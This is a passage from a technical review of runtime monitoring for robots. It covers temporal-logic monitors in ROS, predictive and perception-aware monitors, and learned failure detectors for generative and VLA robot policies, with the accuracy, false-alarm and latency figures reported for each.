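RTAMT, a software library for STL monitors, handles open verdicts by turning a rule about the future into a rule about the past and evaluating it when the window closes. The braking rule becomes "if a person was within 1 m half a second ago, the speed must have been below 0.25 m/s at some point since". An engineer writes the rule in a text file, along with the ROS topics that carry each quantity, and the library creates a node that subscribes to them and publishes the robustness. In tests on a desktop computer, the slowest version took about 0.5 ms per sample. The ROS version assumes that messages arrive at a known, regular rate, so users have to resample any other streams.

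Yamaguchi and colleagues used written rules to locate a fault in a simulated Toyota service robot. They wrote one rule against collisions and separate rules for perception, planning and control, then deliberately made the planner produce bad waypoints. The robot hit a desk. The planner broke its rule before the collision rule was broken, while perception and control followed theirs, which pointed to the planner. This is a good demonstration of using an alarm to identify the cause of a failure, although it covers only one planted fault. Yamaguchi and colleagues also caution that a component can break its rule without harming the whole system.

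RTAMT publishes a number and does not intervene in what the robot does. ROSMonitoring, another tool for ROS, can either record messages for later checking or intercept each message between programs and hold it until a separate program, the oracle, has judged it. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the tool to ROS 2's long-running actions. ROS 2 builds each action from two topics and three services, and the new version links their messages so that the oracle can tell which task a message belongs to.

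Blocking a command is more complicated than deleting a message. If the monitor discarded a request to start a task, the program that sent it would wait forever, so the monitor has to send back a refusal. Once the robot has accepted the task, hiding its progress messages would not stop the robot, so the monitor has to request a cancellation. A mistaken rule can also do more damage in a monitor that blocks commands than in one that only reports violations. If the oracle classifies a cancellation request as a violation, the monitor doesn't pass it on, and the robot continues with a task that somebody wanted to stop.

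Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried the tool on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. One program drove the base and another moved the arm, and neither had complete information about what the other was doing. Three rules coordinated them: the robot may start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position, and while driving it must refuse new arm movements and new requests to open the gripper. In one scenario, a request to open the gripper arrived two metres into a five-metre drive. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box it was carrying; with the monitor, it held on and kept driving. In a second scenario, the monitor blocked an arm movement in the same way. Neither scenario included an attempt to start driving that would have broken the first rule.

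Blocking works well for these rules because each violation begins with a command, and the monitor can use the robot's current state to check whether the command breaks a rule. But the robot breaks the braking rule by failing to slow down, so there is no single command to block, and the monitor would have to issue its own command to prevent the violation.

Holding messages also takes time. Paltrinieri and Ferrando ran 7,600 combinations of settings with a very short task, computing a few Fibonacci numbers. The median run took 6.52 times as long with the monitor as without it, mainly because the task is so brief. Repeated calls between one pair of programs added about 5 to 8 ms per action. With the longest sequences, the median delay across all settings rose to 16.8 ms because those tasks send more and larger messages. Such delays are negligible for a ten-second drive, but they would noticeably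 slow a robot that starts many short actions. The oracle in this test approved everything without evaluating a rule, so a real rule would add to the delay. The tasks also ran one after another, so the test doesn't show how long messages would wait if several tasks needed the oracle at once.

### Predicting a violation

An alarm at the end of the half second comes too late for the person standing beside the robot. Predictive monitors are meant to reach a verdict sooner by considering fewer possible futures. Ferrando and colleagues take those futures from the rover's design model. The rover visits five waypoints and must abandon the mission and return if it measures orange or red radiation. After a red reading, every future in the model ends in an abort, so the monitor can report the failure two events before the rover announces it. On a normal mission, the monitor reported eight events before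 the end that the rover had covered all the waypoints.

These forecasts hold only if the rover follows its model. If it ignored the red reading and drove on, the monitor would reject the run at that move, and the forecast of an abort would no longer apply. The method can therefore work out the consequences of correct behaviour, which helps an operator who needs to replan, but it cannot predict that a wheel is about to slip. It is also slow for large models. Monitoring the rover took 1.84 ms per event on average, but in a stress test prediction time rose from 0.2 ms per event for a model with 10 states to about 700 ms for one with 200.

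Lindemann and colleagues replace the design model with a neural network that forecasts the rest of the run from what has happened so far. They compute the rule's robustness on the forecast, then subtract a margin for overestimation, set by conformal calibration on earlier runs. If the result is still positive, the run will meet the rule with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Suppose that 0.2 s into the example trace the network predicts that the robot will slow to 0.22 m/s in time, which gives a predicted robustness of +0.03. If forecasts overestimated robustness by up to 0.08 in 95% of past runs, subtracting that margin leaves −0.05, and the watcher could warn 0.3 s before the deadline.

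In a flight simulator, Lindemann and colleagues applied this method to a rule that an F-16 must stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. The forecast stayed within its allowed margin of error in 96 of 100 test flights, close to the intended 95%, and none of the flights that the monitor approved broke the rule. In a driving simulator, the monitor wrongly approved one run in 100 under one controller and none under another. A lack of approval is weaker evidence that a run will break the rule, because it may mean only that the forecast is uncertain.

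They also tried a more informative version that puts an error allowance on each future position instead of on the final margin. It shows which part of a rule is in danger of being broken, but it must divide the permitted 5% error among all future steps. With 200 steps, each gets 0.025%, so the method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs to give any finite allowance. They had 5,680 runs from the F-16 simulator but only 200 from the driving simulator, so they left this version out of the driving tests. Both versions assume that the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones. Forecasting whether the robot will break a rule therefore requires training data, even though the rule itself still does not.

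### The distance to the person

The example so far assumes that the measured distance is correct. If the perception software places the person at 1.05 m instead of 0.8 m, the first term of the braking rule becomes +0.05, the robustness becomes max(0.05, −0.03) = +0.05, and the monitor reports that the robot obeyed the rule. The 25 cm error hides a violation, even though the monitor evaluated the rule correctly.

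A monitor can allow for such errors by using the shortest distance consistent with the measurement. If the error can be up to 30 cm, the monitor treats a reading of 1.05 m as 0.75 m and detects the violation it would otherwise miss. The drawback is that the robot must also slow down for some people who are 1.5 m away. When the errors are random, there may be no firm limit on their size. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes that the rules or the guarantees then have to become probabilistic.

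Hoxha and colleagues tested how often a monitor that works only from images can certify a moment as safe. Their monitor estimates the margins from the images, then lowers the estimates so that the reported robustness is no higher than the true robustness in at least 90% of cases. It certifies a moment if the reported robustness is positive. They tested two designs on small overhead images that they drew from recorded Waymo traffic, which are much cleaner than a robot's camera view. For a rule about clearance in front of the car, which was always true in the test data, the better design certified 96.9% of moments. A combination of three harder rules was true 34% of the time, but the same design certified only 2.6% of moments, so a watcher that raised an alarm whenever it lacked a certificate would have been in alarm 97% of the time.

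The 90% guarantee is also an average over all moments, so a monitor can meet it and still miss many violations. One safety-critical rule held at 96% of moments. The less cautious design certified 85.0% of all moments, and 98.5% of its certificates were correct. But because violations were rare, the few wrong certificates covered 31.9% of the moments when the car was breaking the rule. The more cautious design reduced that to 10.4%, though it certified only 71.9% of moments.

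Another approach is to write rules for the perception software itself. *PerceMon* (2021) describes a tool that checks such rules while the system runs. For example, a rule might require that a person clearly visible in one image doesn't vanish in the next. This would catch a flickering detector, but not one that consistently mistakes a person for a coat stand. The perception rule in the simulated Toyota robot could have caught that error, because it compared each estimated position with the true one, which only a simulator can supply.

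### Conditions that have no formula

Standard sensors don't measure some conditions that matter on a robot, such as whether the gripper is holding the object or whether the grasp is going badly. An engineer can train a separate detector for each condition, but Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that these detectors are brittle and that each new condition may need another one.

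One approach keeps the operators of temporal logic but changes the comparisons to work on images. An engineer supplies reference images of a condition, and an existing vision network turns each image into a list of numbers. The condition is true when the current image's list is close enough to that of a reference image. In one example, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not yet grasped, and the threshold distance is 0.409. Over four successive frames the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so "not grasped" stops being true in the fourth frame, when the gripper closes on the object. An engineer can then write rules about the order of events, such as that the robot must not drop an object before reaching the box.

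On five recorded tasks from real robot arms, this method reached an average F1 score of 0.813. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the method finds, and 1 is perfect. A vision-language model that judged the same images scored 0.390, but it was a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The method also got the order of the stages right in four of the five tasks. It failed on the one whose stages were hard for the vision network to distinguish.

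This approach loses some of the advantages of written rules. The threshold comes from labelled examples, the verdict can be wrong even with a perfect camera, and a margin of 0.006, as in the third frame, has no physical meaning that an engineer could act on. Somebody also has to choose the reference images. The images for "the grasp is going badly" would have to show bad grasps, and a grasp can go wrong in more ways than anyone is likely to photograph. Images of good grasps are much easier to collect, since every successful fetching run contains one.

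## The view that traces should be compared with successful runs

Before releasing a control policy, engineers normally test it under conditions where it works, so they already have traces of successful runs. A watcher can learn from these traces what success looks like and raise an alarm when a new run departs from it. Engineers don't have to write a rule for each hazard or make the robot fail on purpose.

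A complete list of failures would be hard to compile even for one simple task. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a single trained policy to control a simulated arm that had to put a square part on a peg. In some runs the part slipped out of the gripper, either early or late. In others it ended up on the peg at one of several wrong angles, or the gripper never picked it up. A detector trained on slips might not recognise a part at the wrong angle. Collecting failures can also damage the robot or its surroundings. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier project that gathered about 2,000 training runs in only about two hours, but its robot could reset its own workspace, which a robot that has just dropped a glass can't do.

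### Comparing successive plans

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) introduced a watcher called Sentinel in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, and much of the later work builds on it. Sentinel also forms a chapter of Agia's dissertation. In their tests, it used 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of the real-world task.

Sentinel relies on the overlap between successive plans made by a robot's control policy. Many learned control policies produce a short plan of future movements, the robot carries out the beginning of it, and the policy then makes a new plan from new images. In a run that is going well, successive plans should roughly agree about the period they both cover.

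In this invented example, a gripper has to pass an obstacle. Each plan covers four steps, and the robot carries out one step before replanning, so the first two plans both include steps 2 to 4. The numbers are planned sideways positions in centimetres, positive to the left of the obstacle and negative to the right.

| Step | Earlier plan | New plan that agrees | New plan that splits |
|---|---|---|---|
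| 2 | +4 | +5 | −4 |
| 3 | +8 | +8 | −8 |
| 4 | +10 | +11 | −10 |

A simple score is the average squared difference between the plans. It is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67 for the pair that agrees and (64 + 256 + 400)/3 = 240 for the pair that splits. Either route would avoid the obstacle, but a robot that keeps switching between them may hit it.

This score can mislead when the control policy is generative, meaning that it draws each plan at random from many possible plans. If both routes are good, two draws may take different routes even though nothing is wrong. Agia and colleagues therefore compare whole batches of plans, using a score they call STAC ("statistical measures of temporal action consistency"). With only two routes, a simplified version would be the change in the share of plans that go left. If half the plans in each batch go left, the score is 0, even though many individual pairs take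 different routes. If every earlier plan goes left and every new one goes right, the score is 1. The real score uses more general statistical distances and adds them up over the run, so slight but persistent jitter eventually triggers an alarm.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on a simulated task called Close Box, in which two mobile robots close a box together. Some boxes were like those in training, and others were different sizes. Across both conditions, STAC detected 99% of the failures that involved erratic movement and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can approach the block from several sides, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%.

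In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to STAC. First, its score can rise when the robot settles on a route, as it must in any successful run. If half the earlier plans go left and all the new ones do, the simplified score is 0.5. Second, STAC adds up the score over the whole run. Failed runs often continue until the timeout, so they accumulate higher totals by lasting longer. In their tests, cumulative scores did much better on tasks where failed runs were far longer than successful ones. Some of STAC's accuracy may therefore come from measuring elapsed time, which a timer could do with less computation.

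### Confident failures

A robot can also fail without moving erratically. It may put an object in the wrong place or stop halfway, even though its successive plans agree. Agia and colleagues call these task progression failures. When they tested STAC under changed conditions that mostly produced such failures, it detected only 44% of the failures.

Sentinel's other component is meant to catch these. It sends a vision-language model the images recorded so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model analyses the robot's progress, then outputs "ok" or "failure". The time limit helps it distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one. The model needs video rather than a single image. In the Close Box task, GPT-4o raised false alarms in 9% of successful runs when given video, but classified every run as a failure when given only one image.

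GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because a stalled robot is usually less urgent than one that is moving erratically. They leave erratic motion to STAC. However, an arm that smoothly carries a pan towards the wrong person would be urgent even though its motion is not erratic. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the speed or accuracy of current models.

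Sentinel runs both checks in parallel and stops the robot if either raises an alarm. On task progression failures, this increased the detection rate to 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that pushes a chair to a table:

| Check | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Video check | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
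| Either check | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The two checks evidently missed different failures, which is the main reason to combine them. But each group had only ten runs, so one run changes a rate by ten percentage points. Agia warns that false alarms can add up. If each check raises them in 5% of successful runs, the two together could raise them in up to 10%.

### Learning what successful observations look like

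FAIL-Detect, a system from Xu and colleagues, monitors what the robot observes, so it does not need a batch of plans at every step. Xu and colleagues tested it with nine scores, using a threshold that varies over the run. Some of the scores also use planned actions, but the one they recommend, logpZO, uses only camera features and the robot's state.

logpZO uses a network trained on successful demonstrations to turn observations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. A familiar observation should end up near the centre, whereas an unfamiliar one may end up far away. The score is the squared distance from the centre. In a two-dimensional example, an observation that ended at (1, 1) would score 1² + 1² = 2, and one that ended at (3, 4) would score 3² + 4² = 25. Probability density in this distribution is proportional to e^(−score/2), so the second point is about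 100,000 times less likely than the first. The network could also estimate how likely the original observation is, but that requires a quantity that is hard to compute for data with many dimensions.

The tests included four simulated tasks and two in which a real two-armed robot had to fold a towel or clean up a spill. Xu and colleagues disturbed the simulated runs by raising the camera 10 cm partway through. In the folding task, they either pulled the towel away after the first fold or started with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar blue spatula. In the cleaning task, they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one.

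Sharp rises in the score often coincided with visible mistakes, such as the square part slipping from the gripper or a hammer falling as one arm passed it to the other. In simulation, logpZO was among the three best scores in 11 of 16 comparisons and STAC in 9. The average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Those averages use the best score in each setting, so a developer who had to choose one score in advance would get somewhat lower accuracy.

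The difference in speed was much clearer. In one simulated task, logpZO took 0.04 s per step on a workstation graphics card, while STAC took 1.45 s because it generated 256 plans each time. STAC also tended to raise alarms after an average successful run would have finished. Xu and colleagues left it out of the real-robot tests because it was too slow. They also omitted Sentinel's video check from the whole comparison, so their results apply to STAC alone.

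### Requiring two signals at once

Observations show the robot's current situation, but its next movements depend on its plans. FIPER, a system by Römer and colleagues, monitors both and raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the plans are uncertain.

FIPER scores observations using two small networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to copy the first's output on observations from successful runs. The copy is accurate for familiar observations and usually poor for unfamiliar ones, so the copying error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity.

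FIPER draws a batch of plans from the current observation and measures how widely they scatter. Variance, the usual measure of scatter, would be misleading here. Suppose half the plans pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², although the control policy has two clear options. If the plans were instead spread evenly over eight positions between those extremes, some would hit the obstacle, yet the variance would fall to about 33 cm². FIPER instead divides the space into bins and computes the entropy, which depends on how many bins the plans occupy and how evenly. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely options and 3 bits for eight, so the less decisive policy gets the higher score.

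FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so a moment of novelty or indecision doesn't trigger an alarm, and the total doesn't keep growing throughout the run.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, pushing a chair and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 66% on a block-sorting task to 96% on chair pushing, and averaged 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. When FIPER detected a failure, it took 30% of the maximum run time on average, compared with 42% for STAC.

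They also tested what happens if either signal is enough for an alarm:

| Signals needed | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | looser | 91% | 35% |
| Either | looser | 100% | 95% |
| Both | stricter | 59% | 13% |
| Either | stricter | 93% | 57% |

Requiring both signals removes most of the false alarms, but the version with the best overall results still interrupts about a third of successful runs. That would be far too many for a robot that works all day, though it might be acceptable in a laboratory where somebody is standing by. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either signal when a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive.

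### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

These methods all assume, to different degrees, that an unusual run is a failing run. The Close Box task is the clearest counterexample. Some of the detectors that Agia and colleagues tested measure only how closely the robot's images resemble those from successful runs. This table gives the detection rate for boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and its last two columns give false-alarm rates.

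| Detector | Failures detected | Familiar boxes | Unfamiliar boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 7% |
| Video check | 69% | 11% | 5% |
| Similarity, general image network | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Similarity, control policy's own features | 100% | 2% | 100% |

The control policy closed 41% of the unfamiliar boxes, and the similarity detectors raised an alarm on all of those successful runs. An alarm triggered by any new box size would have done just as well. With familiar boxes, the detector that used the control policy's own features caught only a quarter of the failures. The policy succeeded in 91% of those runs, so there were few failures to catch, but the missed ones show that a similarity detector can classify a failed run as normal.

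On another task, PushT, a similarity detector performed well because the unfamiliar runs happened to be the ones that failed. Unfamiliarity predicts failure when a control policy copes badly with new situations, and predicts it less well as the policy learns to handle them. For that reason, *EqC* labels runs strictly by their outcome when it tests detectors.

Xu and colleagues defend some of these apparent false alarms. When they set thresholds from ordinary runs and then changed the conditions on the real robot, several scores flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. That is reasonable if the customer cares how the robot folds the towel, but a watcher that reports poor quality needs a different test from one that reports failure, with runs labelled for quality in advance. Xu and colleagues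 also tried setting separate thresholds from successful runs in each changed setting. This reduced the false alarms, but it requires new successful runs whenever the surroundings change, and the robot may have few of those at first.

Combining signals is the usual reply to both problems. Its effect depends on the rule for combining them, as these invented cases show:

| Run | Image unfamiliar? | Plans erratic? | Alarm if both | Alarm if either |
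|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on a new tablecloth, succeeds | yes | no | no | yes, false |
| Ordinary scene, arm wavers and fails | no | yes | no, missed | yes |
| Cup on its side, arm wavers and fails | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cup calmly placed on the wrong shelf | no | no | no, missed | no, missed |

FIPER's rule avoids an alarm for the tablecloth but misses the wavering arm in an ordinary scene. Römer and colleagues argue that this is rarely a problem because most failures involve both signals, and the 91% detection rate on their five tasks supports this claim. The argument would be less convincing for a robot that works in one familiar room, where the scene hardly changes and most failures come from slips and small control errors.

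Neither rule helps detect when a robot uses the wrong shelf. That requires information about which shelf is correct, and successful runs provide it only if the correct shelf is always the same. Sentinel's video check gets this information from the task description.

### How later studies rank the methods

Three studies from 2026 tested these ideas again, two of them on general-purpose robot models such as VLA models. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), a team that includes FIPER's lead researcher, conclude that unfamiliar input alone is not a reliable sign of failure in these models. They fine-tune two copies of a control policy on the same data in different orders. Both copies refine the same random noise into a plan, and a new score measures how far their refinements diverge. A large divergence suggests that the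 training data did not determine what the robot should do.

The new score reached an average balanced accuracy of 72%, against 64% for logpZO, the best of the older methods. It raised false alarms in 19% of successful runs, compared with 42% for logpZO and 46% for FIPER's observation score. FIPER's plan-entropy score reached 61%, down from 74% in the 2025 tests. On the real robot, STAC and plan entropy scored between 43% and 54%, about the same as guessing. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER's two scores separately, so the result does not show how the combined alarm would have ranked. Using the second copy also made each plan take 1.53 times as long to produce on the real robot.

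The other two studies return to comparing successive plans, but use one plan at a time, as in the obstacle example. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six tasks with a real two-armed robot. The average squared difference between overlapping plans gave a balanced accuracy of 95%, compared with 78% for a version of FAIL-Detect that used a copying-error score instead of logpZO, and 75% for FIPER's observation score. FIPER's entropy score could not be used because this control policy always produces the same plan from the same observation.

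That last detail also helps explain why the simple comparison worked so well, because a policy that does not draw its plans at random is less likely to switch between two good routes. The method also averaged 95% on a second version of the policy that does draw its plans at random. In towel folding, however, it detected only half the failures with either version. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the cloth, which can move in so many ways that successive plans are inconsistent even in good runs.

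Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) show in *VLA-FAIL* how much the ranking of detectors depends on the control policy. They tested two VLA models, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household tasks with changes such as new camera angles and object positions. They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds more failures with fewer false alarms. This score also depends on how often the robot fails, so the numbers in this table can be compared only within a column.

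| Method, on LIBERO-Plus | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Plan entropy, from FIPER | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Single-plan comparison | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar internal features | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Alarm on either of the last two | 0.94 | 0.72 |

STAC ranked first for one model and last for the other on the same set of tasks. It was also erratic on the real robot, where with X-VLA it scored 0.98 on a task with cups and 0.18 on one with a drawer. The single-plan comparison was steadier and outperformed STAC on nearly all the real tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suggest this is because the single-plan comparison ignores routes the robot could have taken but didn't. They also divide the disagreement by the robot's speed, since a 1 cm change matters more when the arm is inserting a part than when crossing the table, and they smooth the score so that one change of plan doesn't trigger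 an alarm.

Seligmann and colleagues' combined watcher, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm if either the plans are inconsistent or the model's internal features are unfamiliar, whereas FIPER requires both of its signals. The plan comparison worked best when the arm became jerky, while the internal features were better at catching a robot that kept repeating the same failed attempt. The combination was among the top three methods on nearly every task, though not always the best, and added only 1 to 3 ms to the planning time. It can still miss a robot that stops or ignores its instruction without jerky movement, so they recommend adding a vision-language model to catch those cases, much as Sentinel does.

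Each of these papers ranks its own method at or near the top, and small choices can affect the result. Römer and colleagues reused Sentinel's PushT data and measured a balanced accuracy of 71% for STAC, whereas Agia and colleagues had reported over 90%. Among other differences, the later test averaged over ten threshold levels. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on the test tasks, which probably made every method look better than it would on a new task.

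The most consistent finding is that unfamiliar images are a poor reason to stop a capable robot. Comparing single plans is a sensible starting point because it takes little compute and did well in both studies that tried it, but a developer would still have to check it on the particular model and task, which requires failed runs. Successful runs are enough to build a watcher and limit its false alarms, but, as Agia and colleagues acknowledge, any guarantee about the share of failures it detects would also require failed runs.

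## The view that a watcher should learn from failures

A developer who collects failed runs to test a watcher could also use some of them to train it. Robots produce these runs in ordinary use, but a person or an automatic check has to label how each one ended. A network trained on the labelled runs can learn which unusual events tend to precede failure, such as a cup tipping in the gripper, and which are usually harmless, such as a new tablecloth. *SAFE* makes this argument for VLA models in particular, because they are meant to handle unfamiliar tasks.

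Failures are hard to collect because good robots rarely fail. *SAFE* dropped one simulated task because the robot succeeded in 98% of its runs. At that rate, collecting 30 failures would take about 1,500 runs. Failures are also hard to learn from because the usual label covers a whole run and doesn't show when the trouble began.

### Reading failure from the control policy's activations

SAFE uses activations from the last layer of a VLA model, just before the model turns them into movements. It condenses them into one list of numbers per step, for example by averaging. A small two-layer network converts each list into a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total of these numbers. Outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 over five steps give scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.1. A second version replaces the running total with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier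 steps.

Training uses only the outcome of each run. It pushes the score towards zero throughout successful runs and as high as possible throughout failed ones. The published formula adds each step's output to a running total, so the earliest steps count in the most totals and carry the most weight, although the robot has usually done nothing wrong by then.

The idea depends on failures producing similar activations in the model even when the tasks differ. In a plot of one VLA model's activations, failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region. A run in which the robot dropped a pot entered that region only after the drop.

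They tested SAFE with several VLA models in two simulators. In LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, they trained it on seven tasks and held back three. Across the simulated tests, the running-total version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks and 0.81 on familiar ones. The best competing method, which compares the distances to activations from failed and successful runs, reached 0.74 on unseen tasks. logpZO fell from 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen ones, even though the experimenters had adapted it to learn from failures too. STAC did slightly better than SAFE with one VLA model, and a simple measure of variation in the gripper commands did slightly better with another.

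Results on a real robot arm were much weaker. The experimenters recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, and no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on unseen tasks. They suggest that failures in these more varied tasks have less in common, which would undermine the main idea.

SAFE adds less than 1 ms per step, under 1% of the VLA model's computing time, and trains in less than a minute. Methods that draw ten plans per step slowed the same models by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

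Another detector of this type, in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), flagged 80% of failed runs in simulation and gave false alarms in 2.0% of successful ones. A lower threshold raised these rates to 96% and 6.1%. The test covered 2,772 runs, of which only 135 failed.

### Finding the moment of failure

If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this mislabels many normal movements. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, looks for the informative moments without anyone having to mark them.

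An LSTM gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Training compares only the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful run. The failed run's peak should be higher by a set margin. With a margin of 1, peaks of 0.7 and 0.4 leave a shortfall of 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7, which training reduces. Only one step in the failed run has to score high, so a good grasp in the same run can keep a low score. The successful run's peak may come from an awkward pause from which the robot recovered, and training lowers that pause's score.

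After 50 passes through the data, the program adds a requirement for the scores within each failed run. It treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, and the average score from then on must exceed the earlier average by a margin. For scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the sharpest rise comes at the fourth step. The average is 0.13 before that step and 0.75 from it onward, so the run meets a margin of 0.5. Used alone, this requirement gave a balanced accuracy of only 58% with the VLA model OpenVLA, because the sharpest rise is a poor guide to when the failure starts until the network has learned something about failure. Comparing peaks alone gave 82.5%, and combining the two gave 84.3%.

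Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek with the running-total version of SAFE on tasks that were in neither method's training data. The table gives balanced accuracy. VLABench is another simulator.

| VLA model and tasks | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 79.7% | 91.4% |
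| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 87.8% | 97.2% |

The advantage is consistent on unseen tasks, but SAFE did better on familiar cube tasks, with 99.2% against 96.6%. Park and colleagues set the thresholds to allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs, which is too many for a robot that works unattended. The detector takes about 1 ms per step and trains in about five minutes.

Other researchers estimate when each failure began and remove misleading parts of the recording. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) dates a failure from the earlier of two moments: the last time the robot dropped the object, or the point by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached. It leaves earlier frames out of the training data. Its detector uses named internal features, such as "bowl grasped", so an engineer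 can look up which ones were absent when the alarm sounded. *WorldGuide* (2026) cuts off each failed run shortly after the failure begins, a moment that somebody has to mark. After a first mistake, a robot often repeats the same attempt until time runs out, and the repetitive data can interfere with training.

### Reading progress instead of failure

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) question whether a detector that reads activations needs failed runs. They train a weighted sum of the activations to estimate how much of the task remains. They label each moment of a successful run automatically with the share of the run remaining, which is 75% a quarter of the way through. The score is the estimated share remaining minus the share that should remain at that time in a successful run of average length. If successful runs last 20 seconds on average, half the task should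 remain after 10 seconds, so an estimate of 80% gives a score of 0.30 and indicates that the robot is well behind. A robot that is ahead of schedule never triggers an alarm.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method on 600 simulated runs with π0.5. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 for whole runs, compared with 0.93 for SAFE, which was also trained on 300 failed runs. On unseen tasks, both scored 0.90. SAFE was better at scoring individual time steps on unseen tasks, with 0.87 against 0.79, so failed runs still helped to identify the moment of failure.

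They also measured how early each watcher detected failures with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The table shows the share of failures each watcher had detected by each point in the run. Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, estimates progress from video.

| Watcher | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
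| SAFE, running total | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, retrained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The probe's main advantage is speed. It takes 0.026 ms per step, compared with 0.12 ms for SAFE's running total and 550 ms for Robometer.

On a real arm, the probe had the highest average AUROC for individual steps on unseen tasks, at 0.81, against 0.69 for logpZO and 0.60 for SAFE. The ranking is less clear when training covered all six tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for logpZO, but the plain averages of their six task results are 0.72 and 0.76. Each task had only 20 test runs, and the results vary widely. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 when training included that task and 0.84 when it didn't. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a small spill may barely change the model's activations.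 They tested only π0.5, so it is unclear whether the method works with other VLA models.

### Learning to judge from outside

An outside watcher doesn't need access to the control policy's network. Sentinel's video check, by Agia and colleagues, is an outside watcher that uses a general-purpose vision-language model. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model for monitoring, using large amounts of unlabelled robot video and a small number of labelled runs.

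Ajith and colleagues first train a network on 25 hours of recordings already made while developing control policies. The network learns to predict features of later images from the current images and the robot's commands. It also learns to infer the commands from the change between images and to fill in hidden parts of an image. This training needs no labels and teaches the network how scenes change when a robot acts. Ajith and colleagues then train the watcher on 52 or 100 runs, with labels that mark the task's phase, any failure and the task's completion over time. This labelling takes much more work per run than SAFE's single label. In use, the watcher receives only the instruction and recent camera images.

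With 52 labelled runs, or thirteen per task, RoboMonitor identified the current phase of packing correctly 93.1% of the time, slightly more often than Robometer did with 100. Those 52 runs were too few for it to detect failures well. Its average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, was 45.9%, compared with 59.4% for Robometer trained on the same runs. With 100 labelled runs, RoboMonitor scored 72.0% and Robometer 67.7%.

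Ajith and colleagues used the version of the watcher trained for these tasks to guide a real two-armed robot that packs reels into a box. In 40 trials, the watcher detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them and completed 35 trials. No false alarm triggered a recovery, although 40 trials are too few to rule out a rate of about 7%. Each judgement took 180 to 200 ms, during which a mobile robot moving at 0.6 m/s would travel about 12 cm.

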